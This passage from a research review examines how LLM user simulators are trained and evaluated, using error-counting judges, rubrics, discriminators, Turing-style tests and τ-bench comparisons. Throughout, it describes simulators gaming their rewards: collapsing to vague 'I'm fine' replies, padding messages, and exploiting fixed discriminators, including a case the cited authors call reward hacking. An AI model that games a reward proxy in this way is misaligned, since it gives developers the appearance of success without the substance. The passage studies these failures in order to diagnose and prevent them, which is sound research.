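Two other sets of tasks, Humanual and CoSER, had the opposite problem to Gandhi's. In Humanual, from *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a model writes what a particular real person would write in settings such as emails, chats and comments on the news. In CoSER, it plays characters from novels. For both, Zhou and colleagues at first used judges that subtracted points for mistakes.

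*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) describes how CoSER's judging works. An LLM critic looks for flaws, such as departing from the original dialogue or showing no initiative, and rates the severity of each from 1 to 5. The penalties add up to a score for each dimension, with a correction for the length of the conversation. The correction doesn't necessarily stop a model from making each reply shorter.

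A short, vague reply contains few claims that a critic could mark wrong. The Humanual experts ended up writing replies such as "I'm okay" and "I'm fine", whoever they were supposed to be. A person might well say "I'm fine" in some of these conversations, so a judge that saw one such reply could reasonably accept it, but the model said it too often. Reply lengths also became badly distorted in CoSER.

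Rules that only penalise contradictions have the same weakness, and the consistency-trained model in *PICon* gave similarly evasive answers. A weak judge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues used the much stronger GPT-5.4 as the judge for CoSER, and even a perfect critic would find no mistakes in a reply that makes no claims.

### What the fixes measure

Zhou and colleagues replaced the error counts with rubric-based scoring, in which the judge rates a reply against stated criteria. For Humanual, they added two more rewards, one for matching the length of the real reply and one for using the same words. The collapse stopped, and they report that reply lengths became substantially more realistic.

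Each fix adds another proxy. A rubric can reward replies for showing any listed feature more than human replies do, as Gandhi's completeness score did. Word overlap can reward nonsense, and at ConvAI2 a nonsense string beat every competitor on a measure of this kind. A rubric judge would presumably reject nonsense, so the two rewards cover some of each other's weaknesses.

Length matching is the most promising of the three because it penalises replies that are too short as well as those that are too long. But it compares each reply with a single real one. Suppose half of people answer a message in 2 words and half in 30, and the conversation gives no clue which to expect. If the penalty grows with the square of the difference, the best strategy is to write 16 words every time, which matches the average but is a length nobody uses. Comparing the distribution of generated lengths with the distribution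 of real ones would avoid this.

### Why one reward lengthened replies and the other shortened them

A simple model explains the opposite results. Suppose a real person says exactly one of five equally likely things next. A simulator can include any number of the five in its reply. The table gives the average completeness score, which is the chance that the reply includes what the person said, and the average number of errors, which are points the person did not make.

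| Points in the reply | Completeness | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (human level) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

A simulator that maximises completeness will make all five points, and one that minimises errors will make none of them. Neither reward favours the number of points a person would make. This is overshoot, so a more accurate judge would not prevent it.

Combining the two doesn't help either. If the judge subtracts w for each error, a reply with k points scores k(0.2 − 0.8w) on average. This rises with k when w is below 0.25 and falls when w is above it, so the best reply still contains everything or nothing. At w = 0.25, all lengths score the same. A developer who raised w to shorten replies would see no improvement until they became empty. Real judges are more complicated, but this may help explain why patching one exploit so often produced another.

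Training on log-probability, by contrast, maximises the average log-probability of real replies. This average is highest when the simulator gives each of the five one-point replies a probability of 20%, matching how often people write them. Samples from that simulator make one point each. Giving probability to a reply that lists all five points does not raise the average, because no person wrote that reply.

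The two experiments used different models, judges and conversations, so the contrast between their results is only suggestive. A controlled test would train one simulator on each reward, using the same dialogues. Developers could also run a simpler check before any training, by making a padded and a shortened version of each of a set of real human replies and comparing the reward's scores for all three. If either altered version scores higher than the original, training is likely to push replies in that direction.

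What a judge rewards does not fully predict which flaws a model will exploit, because the model can only learn to exploit flaws that it sometimes produces. In experiments on mathematics answers, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplied how often a model already produced each flaw by how often the judge accepted it. The flaw with the highest product was the first one the model exploited.

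## Rewarding simulators for passing as human

A discriminator learns to distinguish real from simulated conversation using examples of both, whereas the judges in the previous section followed scoring instructions that researchers had written. The simulator earns a reward when the discriminator classifies its conversation as real. In theory, this reward can train a simulator to match the distribution of human conversation exactly, but only if the discriminator keeps learning as the simulator changes.

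### Why a perfect match leaves the discriminator guessing

Suppose a discriminator sees equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Let p(x) be the probability of conversation x among people and q(x) its probability under the simulator. The best possible estimate of the chance that x is real is

D(x) = p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) derived this formula in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, which introduced this kind of training and tested it on images. If the simulator matches people exactly, p(x) and q(x) are equal for every conversation, so D(x) is always 1/2 and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

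In the earlier example, people mention their job in 10% of conversations. The table gives the ideal discriminator's score for conversations with and without a job mention, for simulators that mention a job at different rates.

| Simulator's rate | Score with a mention | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 10% (human rate) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.83 | 0.48 |

A discriminator that keeps up with the simulator rewards it for moving closer to the human rate of job mentions, whether it currently mentions its job too often or too rarely. At the human rate, neither increasing nor decreasing the mentions raises the reward. The discriminator therefore acts like a two-sided score, but nobody has to measure the human rate or even think of counting job mentions. This is its main advantage over distribution matching with a list of chosen features.

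Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training a simulator against an ideal discriminator minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is the average of two KL divergences, one from each distribution to their midpoint. It is zero only for identical distributions and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, so it stays finite even when the simulator never does something that people do. For the simulator that mentions its job half the time, the divergence is about 0.10.

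### How a simulator can exploit a fixed discriminator

If the developer trains the discriminator once, on the simulator with the 50% rate, and never updates it, conversations without a job mention will keep scoring 0.64 and the others 0.17. These scores were accurate for the original simulator, but they always favour leaving the job out, so the highest-scoring simulator never mentions it.

Real conversations have thousands of features, and the same thing can happen with all of them at once. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) explains that the best strategy against a given discriminator is to put all the probability on the one output it rates most likely to be real. This is the distribution collapse that Korbak, Perez and Buckley described. Extremal Goodhart can make it worse, because the output a learned discriminator rates highest may not be humanlike at all.

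Retraining solves the problem only if the simulator changes gradually. If the simulator in the example stopped mentioning its job entirely, a new discriminator would give every mention a score of 1, and a simulator fully trained against it would mention its job every time. The simulator could switch between these extremes indefinitely. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore alternated between training each model briefly, and warned that training the generator for too long between discriminator updates could destroy the variety of its output.

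Optimising even a perfect discriminator's score can overshoot the human distribution if the KL penalty is too weak. The reward log[D(x) / (1 − D(x))] equals log[p(x) / q(x)] for an ideal discriminator. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the tilting formula multiplies q(x) by p(x)/q(x), so the simulator matches the human distribution p(x) exactly after one round. With β = 0.5, the rate of job mentions falls from 50% to about 1%, well below the human rate of 10%.

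### The first adversarial chatbot

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) applied this method to conversation in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, a year after their experiment with three hand-written rewards. They replaced those rewards with the discriminator's estimate of how likely a reply was to be human. They again trained their chatbot on subtitles, and they updated the discriminator five times for each update to the chatbot.

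Training on the reward alone was unstable, and the chatbot's perplexity shot up after a few hours. Li and colleagues explain that if the chatbot happens to get worse, the discriminator starts to recognise all its replies. Every reply then earns a low reward, which marks it as bad but gives the chatbot no example of a good one. To counter this, they followed each reward update with a supervised update on the real human reply, much as Lewis and colleagues did with their negotiators.

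They also scored unfinished replies, so that the reward could distinguish good words from bad ones. If someone asks for a name and the chatbot says "I don't know", the opening "I" is fine and only the rest deserves a penalty.

In 62% of cases, human judges preferred the new chatbot's replies to those of an earlier system designed to avoid generic answers. They preferred the earlier system's replies in 18%. For three-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. The hand-written rewards used the year before had improved whole conversations but had not clearly improved single replies.

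Li and colleagues also found a problem with using a discriminator for evaluation. They trained separate evaluators and measured how often each system's replies fooled them, where 50% would mean that the evaluators did no better than chance. Their best adversarial chatbot fooled the evaluators 9.8% of the time, compared with 37.2% for an ordinary chatbot that sampled words in proportion to their probability, even though the ordinary chatbot's replies were sometimes incoherent or ungrammatical.

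To expose this, they trained a classifier to tell each system's replies from random human utterances. The classifier was right 95% of the time for the adversarial chatbot but only 68% for the sampling one, whose replies were about as unrelated to the conversation as random remarks. A high success rate against a discriminator can therefore mean that the discriminator is weak. When Li and colleagues tested their evaluator on cases with a known answer, such as real dialogues with the replies shuffled, its success rates were off by an average of 19 percentage points.

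### UserLM-2.0

According to Gul and colleagues, researchers largely abandoned adversarial training for text once LLMs arrived. In October 2026 they revived it for UserLM-2.0, a simulator of people talking to a chatbot. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied SFT to the human turns of about 168,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. The SFT model sounded fairly natural but tended to wander off its task, so they added reinforcement learning with this reward for each conversation:

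r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies out its instructions, repeats its own messages or starts writing the assistant's side, and 1 otherwise. If quality is 0, the whole conversation gets no reward. Termination adds 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after finishing its task and subtracts 0.2 if it stops too early.

Coverage is the share of the task's sub-goals that the simulator's messages express, according to an LLM judge. A simulator given the sub-goals could paraphrase the list, so Gul and colleagues hid them. The simulator receives only a general description, such as "get advice about losing weight", while the judge's list might include asking about diet and asking about medication. The simulator has to infer what a person with that aim would want to know.

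Naturalness is 1 if a discriminator gives the conversation more than a 50% chance of being real, and 0 otherwise. The discriminator is a small language model with 395 million parameters. It reads the task description and the user's messages but not the assistant's, because the real and simulated conversations involved different assistants, whose style revealed which conversations were real.

In early runs with a fixed discriminator, simulators reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. Gul and colleagues then retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. Half of its new examples came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in training, so a simulator could not go back to an earlier strategy that the discriminator no longer detected. They later ran each discriminator on conversations from every stage. Discriminators from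 earlier stages usually misclassified the simulator's later conversations as human, while the retrained ones correctly identified its older conversations as simulated.

### Some naturalness rewards were worse than none

To compare rewards, Gul and colleagues ran 2,000 test tasks and scored the conversations with three detectors. They trained a separate version of the first detector for each simulator, to tell that simulator's conversations from real ones, which makes it the strictest of the three. They trained the second on conversations from all the simulators. The third, Pangram, is a commercial detector of AI-written text.

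A conversation passes as natural if at least one detector scores it at 50% or more. It is valid if it also has a quality score of 1, covers at least 80% of its sub-goals and ends properly. The detector columns show average scores.

| | Passes as natural | Strictest detector | General detector | Pangram | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 68.2% | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 27.8% |
| No naturalness reward | 42.0% | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 20.7% |
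| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 7.8% |
| LLM judge, rating 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 10.5% |
| LLM judge, picking the real one | 24.5% | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.1 | 7.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 (full method) | 71.8% | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 46.2% |
| Real conversations | 100% | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 80.2% |

Rewarding only the task reduced the pass rate from 68.2% to 42.0%. Adding a fixed discriminator or an LLM judge, meant to protect naturalness, reduced it much further. All three detectors show this further drop, including Pangram, which was not used in training. This is one of the clearest cases of over-optimisation in a user simulator, because the comparison includes the same training without the proxy.

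The simulator trained against the fixed discriminator had settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts. Those trained with the LLM judges eventually averaged up to 400 words per turn. The judges were also weak from the start. In a preliminary check, the judge that compared two conversations identified the real one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and that was with the best of ten versions of its prompt.

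### Passing one detector out of three

UserLM-2.0 has a slightly higher pass rate than the SFT model it started from, and Gul and colleagues say the method improves task performance without sacrificing naturalness. Results on the individual detectors are less favourable. The average score rose from 50.7 to 59.2 on Pangram, but fell from 50.7 to 36.1 on the general detector and from 25.3 to 9.4 on the strictest one.

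A rule that requires only one success out of three is lenient. If three detectors decided independently and each passed 30% of conversations, 66% would pass at least one. Requiring all three would give a very different result for UserLM-2.0, because its average score on the strictest detector is 9.4, so at most 19% of its conversations can have scored 50 or more on it.

The strictest detector is also the closest to the theory, because it is trained to recognise one particular simulator. A perfect simulator would average about 50 on it. By this measure, reinforcement learning moved the simulator away from the human distribution, but less than it would have without the naturalness reward.

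A loss of variety could explain why the detectors' scores differ. If a simulator repeats a few patterns that are each plausible on their own, a general-purpose detector such as Pangram may not flag any single conversation, while a detector trained on that simulator will quickly learn the patterns. In an extreme case, the version trained without the coverage and termination rewards averaged 78.8 on Pangram, not far below the 85.1 of real conversations, but only 2.7 on the detector trained on it.

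The rise in valid conversations from 27.8% to 46.2% is a real improvement, but it came mostly from the simulator keeping closer to the task. Average coverage rose from 76% to 88%, and the share of conversations that ended properly rose from 63% to 83%. The best previously released simulator produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best prompted assistant, did so 6.7% of the time.

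Part of this improvement may have come from the discriminator. Real users nearly always expressed all of their sub-goals, because an LLM had extracted those sub-goals from their conversations. A discriminator that sees the task description can learn that unfinished tasks are a sign of simulation. The version with no coverage reward still covered 90% of its sub-goals on average.

UserLM-2.0 did behave more like people than the SFT model in some ways. In real conversations, 6.9% of the user's turns express none of the sub-goals, compared with 18.6% for the SFT model and 4.3% for UserLM-2.0. UserLM-2.0 also repeated itself about as often as people do. But it was still wordier, using a median of 59 words per sub-goal, compared with 54 for the SFT model and 34 for people. The coverage reward doesn't penalise extra words, so only the discriminator discouraged them.

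Gul and colleagues measured naturalness only with detectors, so it is unclear whether human readers would notice the habits that the strictest detector picks up.

### Turing-RL and a judge with a capped score

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues took a different approach with Turing-RL, which uses a very large LLM as the discriminator and never retrains it. The discriminator reads a particular user's earlier messages and the current conversation, then compares the user's real reply with a simulated one, without being told which is which. It checks whether each reply responds to something in the conversation, pursues an aim this person might have, and fits their style and usual length.

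The judge's score, s, runs from 1, when the real reply seems much more likely to be the human one, to 7, when the simulated reply does. A score of 4 means that it can't tell. The reward is

r = [min(s, 5) − 1] / 6

The cap gives scores of 5, 6 and 7 the same reward, 0.67. Wang and colleagues added it because, in preliminary experiments, the judge came to rate simulators as more human than the real people, and they regarded this as a form of reward hacking.

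The cap removes the incentive to score above 5, but a simulator that always scores 7 still loses nothing. A fully two-sided reward would peak at 4 and fall on either side.

The cap can also favour safe replies. Real people's replies vary in how typical they are, so an exact copy of a person might score 2 half the time and 6 the other half. Its average reward would be 0.42, while a simulator whose unremarkable replies always scored 4 would average 0.50. Without the cap, the two would tie.

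A separate penalty applied to length. In the chat experiments, a simulated reply could be between 0.6 and 1.4 times as long as the real one without penalty. Outside that range, the penalty grew steadily, and faster for short replies than for long ones. This discourages both padding and the "I'm fine" replies that OdysSim's models produced. Allowing a range also pushes the simulator less towards replies of average length than an exact target would.

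### When people pick the simulator more than half the time

Wang and colleagues trained simulators with 8 billion parameters on Reddit discussions and chats with AI assistants. They recruited 360 people for a version of the Turing test. Each participant read a user's earlier messages, saw a real and a simulated reply side by side, and chose the one they thought the user had written. The table shows how often participants chose the simulated reply. Each figure is based on 600 choices and has a margin of error of about 0.05.

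| | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Similarity reward | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Turing-RL | 0.57 | 0.50 |

A perfect match would achieve a rate of 0.5, so a higher rate is an improvement only up to that point. On chat, Turing-RL's rate of 0.57 was significantly higher than the other two, and Wang and colleagues treat this as the best result. But at that rate, participants could tell the simulator from the human to some extent and tended to label them the wrong way round. The similarity reward, at 0.50, was closer to the target.

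A simulator can beat real people at this test by matching readers' expectations better than people do. In one published chat example, the real user changes the subject, while every simulator carries on from the previous message. On chat, an LLM judge also scored Turing-RL's replies higher than the real ones for how closely they engaged with the conversation and fitted the user. Human raters similarly favoured Synthetic-Persona-Chat over PersonaChat.

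A rate of 0.5 doesn't prove a perfect match either, because the participants may have been poor judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an LLM that took no part in the training, usually identified the real reply more often than a majority vote of the participants did. The Reddit discussions were longer and took longer to judge, and Wang and colleagues advise reading the Reddit results as a broad trend. The safest conclusion from them is that both rewards improved on SFT alone.

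Like other comparisons of single replies, this test couldn't detect a loss of variety. Retraining the judge would discourage this, because the judge could learn that the simulator's replies were too typical. But retraining such a large model would be expensive.

Wang and colleagues also tried the log-probability of the real reply as the reward. It did worse than the other two rewards according to the LLM judge, so they left it out of the human test. This seems to contradict the experiment by Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, in which log-probability training clearly beat training with a judge. But Wang and colleagues dropped the supervised part of that method because their training was more stable without it, and their judge was more than a hundred times larger. The two studies therefore don't settle which approach is better in general.

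### Rewarding a group of personas for covering the human range

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* adds a score that directly measures variety, unlike the rewards described so far. Its method, Persona Policies, leaves the simulator's model unchanged and optimises a program that writes personas for it. For a given task, such as returning a pair of shoes, the program writes ten descriptions of how a customer might communicate. One might describe a distracted commuter who sends fragments, and another a sceptic who holds back personal details. An LLM repeatedly rewrites the program, and a search procedure keeps the versions that score best.

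The score depends on 19 features of each simulated user's messages, including words per turn, politeness and how often the user objects to what the agent says. A discriminator uses these features to estimate the probability that the user is human. The researchers trained it once, on real conversations and those of the default simulator, and then kept it fixed. They recognised that the program might learn to exploit the discriminator, so they added a second score for coverage, which compares the whole group of personas with the whole set of real users.

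Treat each user as a point whose position is given by the 19 features. If H is the set of real users and F the set of simulated ones, the error is

err = average over H of the distance to the nearest point in F
 + average over F of the distance to the nearest point in H

The first part is large when people behave in ways that no persona comes close to. The second is large when a persona behaves like nobody in the human data. Coverage turns the error into a score between 0 and 1:

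coverage = max(0, 1 − err / 2d)

Here d is the average distance between two real users.

Suppose message length is the only feature, and three real users average 5, 10 and 30 words, so d is 16.7. The table compares three groups of simulated users.

| Simulated users' lengths | Error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 8.3 | 0.75 |
| 4, 12, 60 | 18 | 0.46 |

A discriminator that scores users one at a time could give the second group a perfect score, since each member writes like a real person. Coverage penalises that group for leaving out the shortest and longest messages. It penalises the third group for a similar gap and for including someone unlike any real user.

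Coverage measures the range of human behaviour, not how common each kind is, so a simulator could score perfectly while making rare behaviour common. If eight simulated users averaged 5 words, one averaged 10 and one averaged 30, coverage would still be perfect, even though the real users are evenly divided among the three lengths.

### What the coverage reward achieved

The researchers tested the method on customer service, programming help and ordinary chatbot conversations from WildChat. This table covers two of the tests. Human-likeness is the discriminator's average estimate. Alignment, which was not part of the reward, compares the average simulated user with the average real one on the same 19 features.

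| | Human-likeness | Coverage | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: real users | 0.95 | 0.61 | 88% |
| Retail: default simulator | 0.11 | 0.05 | 35% |
| Retail: Persona Policies | 0.78 | 0.60 | 77% |
| WildChat: real users | 0.99 | 0.70 | 81% |
| WildChat: default simulator | 0.07 | 0.00 | 37% |
| WildChat: Persona Policies | 0.99 | 0.53 | 50% |

Real users score below 1 for coverage because a small group of people cannot show the full range of behaviour in the data. The retail comparison slightly favours the simulator because it compares ten personas with groups of only three real users.

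In retail, all three measures improved, including the one that was not in the reward. A separate comparison of whole distributions, using a different underlying model, supports this. Averaged over the 19 features, the simulated users' distribution overlapped with the human one by 79%, up from 56% for the default simulator. Average message length fell from 55 words to 11, close to the human average of 9. The average opening message fell from 72 words to 13, which is below the human average of 20 but much closer to it than before.

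The WildChat results look more like a case where the proxy has stopped working. The discriminator rated the simulated users as highly as real ones, but the simulated users' alignment was only 50%, compared with 81% for real users. On the features for asking for and giving clarification, the simulated users were slightly less like people than the default simulator was.

This could happen partly because the discriminator was trained only to separate people from the default simulator, whose long messages made that easy. In one of the retail versions, three features related to message length accounted for about two-thirds of the discriminator's decisions. A program that corrected the length of messages could earn most of the reward while changing little else. Coverage gave some protection, and the lower coverage score on WildChat did indicate a problem, but coverage made up only half of the final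 score.

In a blind test on retail conversations, 16 annotators judged the users generated by Persona Policies to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real users and 46.5% for the default simulator. This is good evidence that individual conversations became more convincing. Unlike Turing-RL's result on chat, the score is barely above that of real users.

The researchers also repeated the search using sentence embeddings instead of the 19 features to describe behaviour. These embeddings are long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a text. Human-likeness reached 0.70, similar to the original 0.78. But real users and LLM simulators did not overlap in the embeddings, so the two-sided coverage score no longer distinguished good simulators from bad ones. The researchers had to drop the half of the error that penalises personas whose behaviour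 matches nobody in the human data.

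## Whether human-like scores make a simulator useful for testing AI agents

A simulator that talks like a person is useful for testing only if agents do about as well with it as they do with real users. Two studies from 2026 checked this on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or exchanging a keyboard. The agent can read and change records in a database, and it has to follow company policy. It succeeds if it leaves the database in the right state and gives the customer any information the task calls for. An LLM normally plays the customer, but both studies had people do it instead.

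### The same agent with different customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the LLM that played the customer. Over 115 retail tasks, the same agent, GPT-4o, succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two tests could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

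They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had run each task five times with a simulated customer and chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the agent averaged 50% in simulation. With American participants it averaged 45.2%, but the difference was this small partly because larger errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On tasks that the agent had never completed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. The gap between the simulated and human results averaged 15.1 percentage points across the difficulty levels.

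Some of that gap is probably due to chance. An agent with a true success rate of 30% fails five times in a row about one time in six, so it may have failed a few of the apparently impossible tasks only through bad luck. A second set of simulated conversations would have shown how much of the gap was luck, but Seshadri and colleagues don't report one.

Differences between groups are harder to explain this way. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for White participants and 20.3 points for Black participants. A single default customer cannot represent both groups, even if it closely matches the average of all users.

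Correcting one unrealistic habit had mixed effects. The simulated customer used polite phrases in 39.2% of its turns, about twice the human rate of 19.9%. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to be polite at most once or twice per conversation, the gap shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but grew by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

The agent also failed for different reasons with simulated customers than with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, where the customer more often caused the problem. A developer who studied only simulated failures would learn little about how the agent copes with customers who misunderstand the task or follow only part of it.

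### The Sim2Real benchmark

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* covers all 165 airline and retail tasks in τ-bench. The researchers recruited 451 people, collected three human conversations per task, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose LLMs made the tasks easier for the agent than people did. The researchers attribute this to simulated customers cooperating too much, though they didn't measure the effect of cooperation separately.

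To score human-likeness, they count features such as short messages, hedges and accusations, and compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

Similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

The similarity score falls whether a simulator shows a feature more often or less often than people do. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of turns and people in 7.3%, so its similarity score is 67. A simulator that expressed uncertainty at half the human rate would also score 67. The User-Sim Index averages six parts: four groups of these features, how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The human row in the table compares different groups of participants with each other.

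| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall index of the 31 simulators. A human-like style did not guarantee realistic test results. GPT-4o had one of the lowest style scores, yet the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points across difficulty levels, only slightly more than the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. For Qwen3-235B, which had a style score of 60.8, the difference was 11.7 points. The results for the two simulators are too similar to rank them, but they provide no evidence that the better style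 helped.

On 50 tasks, the researchers also tried to fix the behaviour by prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Default prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
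| Turns with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Overall index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and the timing of information improved, but uncertainty rose from about the human level to twice that level. The instruction to show frustration didn't increase emotional language. The average error in the agent's success rate grew from 18 to 29 points. This small experiment used only one prompt, but it shows overshoot without any training.

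Zhou and colleagues report that OdysSim, the Carnegie Mellon simulator, came much closer on one part of the benchmark, scoring 93.2 for reactions against 93.5 for people. DeepSeek-V3.1 kept a small lead on the overall index because it did better on the agent's success rates and on ratings of the agent.

The reactions score counts emotional words, accusations and changes of plan across all of a customer's turns, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. A simulator could therefore match the human rate even if it complained at random moments.

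Of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, participants judged 70.6% to be successful. They also judged a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. A simulator could therefore reproduce the benchmark's results exactly and still be a poor predictor of whether customers would be satisfied.

### Damaging simulators on purpose

Human-likeness scores used to choose a simulator should at least fall when the simulator gets worse. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tests this by damaging a simulator in ten known ways and checking whether existing evaluation suites detect the damage.

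The researchers started from real sessions in which a person worked with an agent to make something, such as a web app, game or document. An LLM extracted a profile from each session, describing the person's goal, requirements, writing style and conditions for stopping. The simulator then replayed the session with a new agent, starting from the person's real opening message. It could inspect the files the agent produced and decide whether to accept them. For each undamaged replay, the researchers ran a damaged one with the same session and agent, changing only part of the simulator's set-up.

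They adapted the evaluation suites from three earlier studies. *SimulatorArena*'s scores include one for how closely the simulated user's writing resembles the real user's. VISTA checks that simulated users stick to their profile, knowledge and goal. SWE-Together, which was made for testing coding agents, checks whether simulated users make the requests that the real user made. A suite counted as detecting a type of damage if at least one of its scores reliably fell.

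| What the damaged simulator did | *SimulatorArena* | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured one agent | No | No | No |
| Stayed dissatisfied with good work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approved broken work | Yes | No | No |
| Stopped early | No | No | Yes |
| Gave all its requirements at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pursued a different goal | No | Yes | No |
| Forgot its requirements | No | No | Yes |
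| Changed its writing style | Yes | No | Yes |
| Helped the agent debug | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed language | Yes | Yes | No |

The suites detected six, five and six of the ten. None detected a simulated user who favoured one agent, which is a serious omission when comparing agents.

Even these counts are generous, because they credit a suite with detecting damage when one of its scores falls, including when its overall score rises. *SimulatorArena*'s writing score fell when the simulator approved broken work, but its combined score rose, as did those of the other two suites. In comparisons between sets of 100 sessions, the simulator told to accept broken work beat the undamaged one on all three combined scores almost every time, so a developer using any of them to choose a simulator would almost always have picked the one that approved broken work.

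This is partly because corrections and expressions of frustration lower the total score in SWE-Together, and the approving simulator made about seven fewer corrections per conversation. Fewer corrections may indicate a better coding agent, but not when the simulated user should have objected and didn't.

Human readers also had trouble spotting the damage. Shown a damaged replay beside an undamaged one, they picked out the damaged one 56% of the time, counting an "unsure" answer as half right. Their accuracy was 66% when the damage was approval of broken work and 53% when it was favouring one agent.

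Undamaged simulators sometimes make the same mistakes. In one example, a user had asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and banner. One agent drew both images and saved the files, while another only supplied prompts for an image generator. The simulated user called both packages "perfect". Each reply sounds natural, but comparing them doesn't help determine which agent is better.

### Rankings, populations and individual users

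The researchers propose measuring simulators at three levels. One of these, the ranking level, tests whether a simulator puts agents in the same order as real users do. An LLM judge labels the user's reactions. Each agent gains points when users accept its work or finish the session, and loses points when they correct or reject it. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, then measures how closely the simulated ranking matches one based on about 1,000 separate real sessions per agent.

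At the population level, the evaluation compares overall patterns of behaviour, such as the mix of actions, message length and the share of information that comes from the user. At the individual level, an LLM judge checks whether the simulated user in each replay kept the same goal, requirements, style and standards as the user in the original session.

The researchers tested six simulators on 351 real sessions from 348 people in 23 languages, and used nine agents for the rankings. Three of the simulators are their own and use the profiles described above with different LLMs. All scores are out of 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the other three.

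| | Ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| *SimulatorArena* | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led at all three levels. The two that ranked the agents least accurately, τ²-bench and MIMESIS-9B, matched population patterns better than *SimulatorArena*, which ranked the agents most accurately. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so *SimulatorArena*'s Kendall's τ of 0.67 means it put about 30 pairs in the right order, compared with about 26 for the Sonnet 5 simulator. With so few agents and simulators, the exact order could easily change. The same LLM judge labelled real and simulated reactions, so any bias it has could make the rankings agree more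 than they should.

### Right patterns, wrong goal

Matching the human distribution across a population doesn't ensure that each simulated user behaves like the person it represents. Suppose half of customers want a refund and half want an exchange. A simulator that always swaps the two still asks for refunds half the time. Every simulated customer asks for the wrong thing, yet the overlap with the human distribution is perfect and the KL divergence is zero.

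Ni and colleagues' definition of simulation avoids this problem because it conditions on Ψ, the information about a particular speaker. Most population measures leave Ψ out. The log-probability of real messages still depends on it, since the simulator has to predict what this person said next. But this measure works only on conversations that have already happened, because once a new agent replies differently, there is no real next message to predict.

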